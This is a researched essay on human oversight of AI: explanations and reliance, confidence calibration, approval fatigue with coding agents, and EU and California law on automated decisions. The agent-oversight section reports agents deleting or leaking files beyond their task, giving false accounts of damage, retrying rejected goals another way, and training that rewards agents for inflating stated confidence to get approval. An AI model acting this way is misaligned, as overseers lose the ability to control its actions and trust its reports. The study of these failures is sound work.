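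Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results for full stated reasoning are more favorable than that. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two, and it produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments (60.4%). Each group had only 25 people, so differences of several points could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments still look better when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

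In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy didn't improve, and people distinguished somewhat less well between right and wrong predictions than they had without explanations.

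The strongest evidence that explanations do help also comes from LSAT questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. With explanations, they accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% instead of 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% instead of 28%). These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations outscored the AI by more than 12 percentage points.

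Fok and Weld's argument is consistent with this result, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. But that doesn't account for why explanations by human experts helped much less in the same experiment (55.5%), or why the short human-written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' study didn't help. The type of task alone doesn't determine whether an explanation works, so a hospital or law firm has to test the explanations its staff will see.

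The length of an explanation can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. They were more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, both with long explanations, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With just a phrase such as "I am not sure", the figure was 57%, a difference that could easily be chance.

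### Confidence that separates right from wrong

The models in that study had useful information that their explanations didn't convey. Their internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs, while the figure for people who read the models' ordinary explanations was about 60%. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better. The models are old, but the experiment suggests that a short, accurate statement of doubt can be more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

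An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help people decide which answers to reject. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They measure it by how often the AI is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means the AI is always more confident in the right answer.

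In one test, 110 people watched coloured dots move across a screen and judged which colour was most common. They were 55% accurate before they saw the AI's answer and confidence.

| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | Accuracy people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The last AI was 11 points less accurate than the others, but people did as well with it as with the best of them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose someone who is 55% accurate alone can always tell from the AI's confidence whether it is right. With the 66% accurate AI, she accepts its 66 right answers in every 100 cases and gets about 19 of the other 34 right herself, for a total of 85. With the 55% accurate AI, the total is about 55 + 25 = 80. The 11-point gap between the AIs shrinks to about five points when she works with them,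 because she correctly answers over half the cases they get wrong.

A hospital that compares two scan readers should therefore measure their sensitivity as well as their accuracy. This would be harder than the dots experiment made it look, because the researchers could set the AI's sensitivity almost as high as they liked. When an AI makes confident mistakes, the radiologist gets no warning of the mistakes she most needs to catch. A low confidence score can prompt her to look again, but it doesn't indicate what she should look for.

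### Learning when the AI fails

Most experiments give people little chance to learn how far they can trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included such feedback.

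When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. For example, a radiologist might learn from feedback that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the edge of the image.

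The positive estimate comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, and explanations still didn't help them more than confidence scores did. Feedback is promising, but it may work mainly by teaching people how good the AI is, which doesn't require explanations.

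Feedback is also hard to arrange at work. The radiologist may wait weeks to hear what a surgeon found. Surgeons rarely operate on knees that she and the AI both called normal, so she will hear about false alarms much more often than about missed tears. If she learns only from the cases she hears about, she may trust the AI's normal findings more than she should. Practice on old scans with known results would avoid this.

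### Explanations and responsibility

Many researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by luck. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and an officer follows the AI's advice to refuse both. If only one would have repaid, the definition calls his reliance inappropriate for that applicant and appropriate for the other, although he had the same evidence for both. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether he had good reason to expect the AI to do better than he would. This is also a fairer test of responsibility, because it judges him only on how he used the evidence he had.

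By that test, an explanation supports a radiologist's responsibility if it gives her something she has time to check and that would change her decision if it were wrong. A tear highlighted on the scan can do this, but a written description of the tear does so only if she compares it with the scan. If checking takes as long as reading the scan herself, she has to either do the full reading or sign without checking, and the workload in a busy hospital will push her towards signing.

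A plausible explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, because it removes their reason to look further. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65% of people said they would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar problem when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

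The explanation also gives the radiologist an answer if a patient asks why she signed. She can say that the fibres looked interrupted, and she may believe that this was her own judgement. But if she never checked the explanation against the scan, she is repeating the AI's reason to the patient without having tested it, as she was supposed to.

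## Human control over AI agents that act on their own

When an AI reads a knee scan, nothing happens to the patient until a radiologist signs the report. An AI agent carries out a whole task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code or sending messages, and some take effect before anyone reviews them. An agent asked to clear a hospital's backlog of knee patients might search the records, rank patients by urgency, move appointments, merge duplicate files and write to surgeons.

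*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Every pass involves small decisions, such as which of two addresses is current, and later steps build on them. Much of the agent's capability comes from continuing without a pause, because an agent that waits for approval after every step works no faster than the person who approves the steps.

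### How much a person can review

Suppose the agent takes 600 actions an hour and the hospital's appointments manager needs 30 seconds to judge one. She can review 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. In general:

share reviewed = 3,600 ÷ (seconds per review × actions per hour)

If she supervises three such agents, she can review less than 7% of their actions. To review every action by just one agent, she would have to spend only six seconds on each or make the agent wait for her, in which case an hour of its work would take five hours.

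It also matters which actions she sees. If six of the 600 are harmful and she picks 120 at random, she will see about one of the six. A program that picks the 120 riskiest actions might show her five, but then the program largely determines which actions she judges.

This arithmetic assumes that the manager can judge each action separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, the agent may have permission to read the patient list and to email a supplier. Each action is harmless alone, but together they could send patients' details outside the hospital. To stop that, she has to remember the first action when the second reaches her, perhaps 200 actions later.

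### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. As the requests accumulate, reviewers tend to scrutinize them less, which is known as approval fatigue.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the approval request told the user too little, such as by showing a script's name but not what the script would do. Zhong and colleagues think people turn the requests off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

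Most of the 105 cases therefore involve people who had stopped reviewing, rather than people who reviewed and missed something. The model's mistakes contributed to more reports (168), as did failures in the surrounding software (218). The reports also can't show how often review fails, because few people post online about mistakes they caught in time.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

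Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they risked less than someone working on their own project. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But even early in a session, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so rest breaks alone would not have fixed the problem.

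In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In his simulation, a program scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action she reviews until she reaches her capacity. After that, each review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, her chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

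| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions missed at the best threshold | Dangerous actions missed when she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 22% | 39% |

At the best threshold, the human reviewer received 64% to 72% of the actions. Above that share, the extra requests were mostly for safer actions and used up attention she needed for the dangerous ones.

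This simulation had no human participants, and its result follows from the assumption that attention declines. The testers' results support that assumption, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, rationing her attention can't raise her catch rate above 17%. The scores may also be unreliable, because what counts as risky is partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers, the "cautious" one called 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one 87.

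### Whether oversight is fading or changing form

People who use agents a lot supervise them differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

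Anthropic concludes that users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions may also mean that the agent needs less correction. Within Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

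The evidence could also mean that oversight is fading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users give agents more freedom and lose the chance to refuse each action, but interrupt only about four more times per 100 turns. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

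Anthropic's data from other companies' agents show a similar pattern. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Comparing how well each kind of user oversees agents requires knowing what share of harmful actions each stops, which interruption counts don't measure. If approval catches only about 14% of dangerous commands, as it did in the test with paid testers, experienced users gave up little protection when they turned it off. But that doesn't mean watching works better. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching a turn that long means staying alert while almost nothing goes wrong, which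 people struggled to do with older kinds of automation.

Programming is also a favourable case, because people can test software by running it before they release it, whereas a hospital can't test a letter to a surgeon that way. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to watching and intervening may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

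### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

Watching an agent works only if the person watching can recognize a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents weakens this ability. In outline:

1. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs skill at the task, attention and a grasp of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves.
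3. An agent takes over the work and leaves people to watch and approve.
4. The longer people oversee an agent in this way, the worse they become at it.

They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing her own. At some point she may no longer notice when a clause is missing.

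Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it in training. Tired users approve text that is confident and easy to skim, so training could produce agents that write more of it. This would make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the evidence for that premise is suggestive. The best-known support is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had introduced it than before. The study can't establish that AI caused the whole decline. Even if it did, the doctors may have been less attentive without its prompts rather than less skilled, and attention might return sooner than skill. These doctors also still carried out the procedure themselves.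 Someone who hands an entire task to an agent gets less practice and so could lose more skill, but the study can't show that.

Other evidence concerns people who never acquired the skill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings that showed weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The recordings are weak evidence of lasting harm, since a brain would presumably do less whenever a machine does part of the work.

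In Anthropic's figures, experienced users interrupt agents more often than newer users do. If using an agent quickly eroded judgement, they should interrupt less. But skills may fade over years, and 750 sessions may take only months. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorize. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The first argument is stronger, because practice at judging search results doesn't teach people to follow a plan already under way.

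The argument doesn't account for skills that can safely disappear. The appointments manager can get slower at typing letters, but she still needs to recognize when a patient can't wait. She could keep that skill by ranking some patients herself each week. A hospital therefore has to work out which judgements its staff will still make before it can tell which skills they need to practise.

### When an agent should ask

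A hospital could have the agent stop and ask whenever it is unsure, instead of relying on a person to notice trouble. That works only if the agent's stated confidence is honest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that this requirement conflicts with two other things people want from agents.

In their model, the agent chooses an action and reports how confident it is that the action will succeed. A fixed rule approves the action if the confidence is high enough, say 90%. The three aims are:

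- **Helpfulness:** the agent always chooses the most valuable action.
- **Calibration:** its stated confidence always equals the true chance of success.
- **Autonomy:** the rule approves everything it proposes, so it never has to wait for a person.

The proof mainly assumes that the agent has information about its chance of success that the overseer lacks, and that in some cases the most valuable action has a true chance of success below the threshold. Suppose the hospital's agent finds two files that seem to belong to the same patient. Merging them would be the most useful step, but there is only a 70% chance that they belong together.

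1. To be fully helpful, the agent has to propose the merger.
2. To be calibrated, it has to report 70%.
3. The rule requires 90%, so it rejects the merger.
4. The agent is therefore not fully autonomous.

It can achieve any two of the aims by giving up the third:

| What the agent does | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Proposes the merger, reports 70% and waits for a person | Autonomy |
| Proposes the merger, reports 90% and goes ahead | Calibration |
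| Adds a note linking the files, which is 95% likely to be right, and goes ahead | Helpfulness |

The last option exists only if there is a safer action that clears the threshold.

The impossibility result only rules out achieving all three aims perfectly. If only 2% of the agent's best actions fall below the threshold, it can be completely helpful and honest and still act alone in the other 98% of cases, which would be enough for most hospitals.

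The more worrying result is that training can reward an agent for overstating its confidence. Suppose training penalizes an agent by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the true chance. If the true chance is 70% and the agent reports 90%, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. If training also rewards the agent by more than 0.04 for getting its action approved, it scores better by overstating its confidence. Lovén and colleagues explain that this can happen without the agent deliberately planning to deceive anyone. Training can favour inflated reports simply because they score better.

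An overseer who knows the size of the reward can raise her approval threshold to offset it. Suppose she wants to approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent. She sets the threshold at 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9. Agents with a true chance between 80% and 90% will then claim 90%, while for those below 80% the penalty for claiming 90% exceeds the reward. She approves the right actions, though many of the reports are inflated. If approval is worth more than 0.04, this fails because the threshold would have to exceed 100%.

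Checking past reports against results helps, but small exaggerations take many cases to detect. Lovén and colleagues use a standard bound under which about 150 similar cases are enough to detect an overstatement of 20 percentage points, with at most a 5% risk of missing it and at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. For an overstatement of five points, the same bound gives about 2,400 cases.

Ordinary calibration tests can also miss the problem, because an agent passes them if it reports its average success rate for every action. If that average is 95%, every report clears the threshold and the rule never stops the agent.

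A useful agent therefore has to stop sometimes, and its developers shouldn't reward it for avoiding questions. How sure it should be before it acts depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance of success, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, then it should ask whenever

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question takes a minute of the manager's time. If a wrongly moved appointment takes ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a wrongly merged file takes 1,000 minutes to fix, it should ask when the chance is above 0.1%. These thresholds assume that the manager gives the right answer. Because of approval fatigue, each question also makes the manager a little less careful with the next, so the agent should count a question as more than the minute it takes.

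Claude Code partly fits this pattern. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### Which decision a person can own

A decision remains a person's only if she has effective control over it as well as the official right to make it. With an AI agent, that decision could be about a single action, the plan, the goal or the outcome.

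The manager can individually control only a few of the 600 actions an hour. Her refusals can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that agents distinguish between a user rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may try to get the same result in a different way.

People examine plans much more critically than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan is also short enough to judge as a whole. However, an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Unless the software holds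 the agent to the plan, the manager's approval doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

The goal is the easiest thing for her to take responsibility for, since she sets it, but it leaves a lot unspecified. Among the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 and went beyond the task in 50. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. She therefore has to set limits along with the goal, such as "never cancel an urgent appointment".

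People may be reluctant to commit to such limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the first group.

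Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in the group with rules, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People had approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Yan's figures imply that this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and that the group that judged every action blocked about 60%. Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The tasks were very different, and Yan's participants faced at most 18 requests, about familiar matters such as spending and email.

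Patients care about the *outcome*, and the manager can review it at the end of the day, but by then she can correct only what is reversible. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from the damage, 40% involved permanent loss. She also can't rely on the agent to tell her what went wrong. Of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. She may still have to answer for the result, but that doesn't mean she decided it.

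Most realistically, she would decide the goal, its limits and the plan, and individually approve only actions that nobody can undo. Those may be few, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the hospital's agent would take about five such actions an hour, and she could spend ten minutes on each. An agent that writes to patients all day would take many more. This arrangement also requires a way to identify irreversible actions before they happen. Even a series of reversible actions can do harm, as when a patient waits three extra weeks because the agent moved her appointment several times.

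For the other 595 actions an hour, the manager is in the same position as the official who sets a benefits threshold and never sees a claim. She can explain why she chose the goal and the limits, and answer for the risk she accepted. If the agent moves a patient's appointment, no person made that decision, and the patient needs someone with the time and authority to move it back.

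## Human review in law and in practice

European law gives a loan applicant turned down by a computer the right, in some circumstances, to have a person look at her case again. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

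European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human review is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

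The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The reasoning runs:

1. "Decision" is a broad term in the GDPR and can include the result of a credit calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. According to the German court, a low score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affects the applicant.
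4. The score is therefore a decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges wanted to close a gap that could leave an applicant with no explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so this kind of scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided an exception.

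The ruling makes it legally important how often people depart from a score, but it sets no threshold. A bank whose staff overrule 10% of low scores can't tell from the judgment whether that is often enough. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an organisation that runs its own AI, since the judges stressed that this case involved three parties.

A test based on reliance also can't distinguish good reliance from bad. Two loan officers may each follow a well-tested score in 99 cases out of 100, even though one reads every file and the other reads none. If a bank encouraged more overrides to stay outside Article 22, those overrides could make its decisions worse, as overrides by most judges did in the bail study.

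### What the applicant can ask to know

An Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna, the information she received suggested she was creditworthy.

That court appointed an expert, who recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the surrounding 12 months, so that she could check that the formula was the one actually used.

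In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

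The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and "concise" and "intelligible" require a legible one. Rao's theorem shows that a short account of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, but CK needs an account of only one case. The CJEU suggests it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual can be both short and exactly right.

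A counterfactual is less certain to help her contest the decision, although the judges call that the main purpose of the right. It doesn't justify the rule behind a refusal, so it gives her little to say against that rule.

The right also depends on the decision being automated. If a loan officer reads an applicant's file, considers the score and refuses the loan himself, the GDPR gives the applicant no clear right to the same explanation. Greater human involvement can therefore reduce the information the applicant receives.

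### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap by regulating "high-risk" systems. This category covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. It also covers AI in regulated products, which generally includes medical devices.

Article 13 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The companies must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and oversight. Article 14 requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training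 and authority.

Article 86 lets a person ask what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human made it. The decision must be based on one of the listed systems and significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the listed uses, except those in critical infrastructure. The loan applicant could use it against her bank, but the patient whose knee scan was read wrongly generally couldn't use it against the hospital.

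Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amended *Article 113* postpones the sections containing Articles 13, 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow aren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

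| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | The organisation that decides, or the scoring agency | Applies |
| Explanation of automated decisions (GDPR, Article 15) | The same | Applies |
| Interpretable output and instructions (AI Act, Article 13) | The system's maker | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Design for human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | The system's maker | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
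| Explanation of decisions based on listed AI systems (AI Act, Article 86) | The organisation using the system | Not expressly postponed, but its effect is unclear |

Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed sections. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that dates the amendments don't mention stay the same. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today might therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

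### California's test of human involvement

California has a more specific definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover significant decisions, such as hiring, in which a business uses a system's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to meet three conditions:

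- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who approves 500 rejections a day may meet California's first and third conditions, but he fails the second for every application he doesn't read. The definition comes close to effective control, although it doesn't mention time. A recruiter who reads every application and agrees with the AI each time would pass, whereas under the German ruling his agreement would be a sign that the score had determined the outcome. California's test is fairer to him but harder to enforce, because a company's records show whether he clicked "reject" but rarely whether he analysed anything.

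### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the US policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that they can do harm. His argument runs roughly:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.
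3. The condition therefore gives little protection against a flawed algorithm.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it gives the agency and the software's seller a reviewer to blame when something goes wrong.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a reason to allow such algorithms.

The reviewer then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

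An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the claim about people's abilities. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some worked with an AI that discriminated and others with one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

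Part of the problem may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. An auditor with access to all the decisions can compare results across groups, so the experiment gives a stronger reason to test the AI for discrimination than to train recruiters to spot it.

Green's claim that oversight makes bad systems look safe has less direct evidence. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux said that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. This makes Green's claim plausible, but it doesn't show that agencies would have rejected particular algorithms if they had been unable to promise a human reviewer.

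Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would then examine and approve the plan. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system and can still reject it, rather than on a clerk who encounters its errors one at a time.

Laux would also test the reviewers. An organisation can comply with a checklist by handing someone two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. To find out whether the instructions work, it has to measure how the person performs afterwards, which he concedes is slow and expensive. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that reviewers rely on colleagues they can consult, developers who can correct the system and the people affected by the decisions. She worries that confident AI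 outputs will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice.

Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. A committee can approve a system as carelessly as a clerk can approve a single file, and people whose files contain mistakes still need someone to correct them.

### What records of real reviews show

Workplace records can show how people did their reviews, including how long they took and how often they changed a result. They usually can't show what would have happened without the reviewer, because nobody observes the alternative decision or its consequences.

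From 2014, Polish jobcentres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer assigned each profile based on an interview, and a clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. It linked this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the regulations behind it.

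The override rate alone doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, because a perfect clerk would have changed only one profile in 200 if the computer had been right 99.5% of the time. The clerks' reasons for leaving profiles alone are better evidence. A clerk who leaves a profile alone because she is afraid of her supervisor lacks effective control, however accurate the computer is.

The time reviewers spend on each case can be more conclusive. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for tests and treatments that weren't on its approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, company doctors signed off more than 300,000 refusals, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

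Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that doctors weren't reviewing individual files, though it doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. A longer average wouldn't have proved that the reviews were good either, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

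Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

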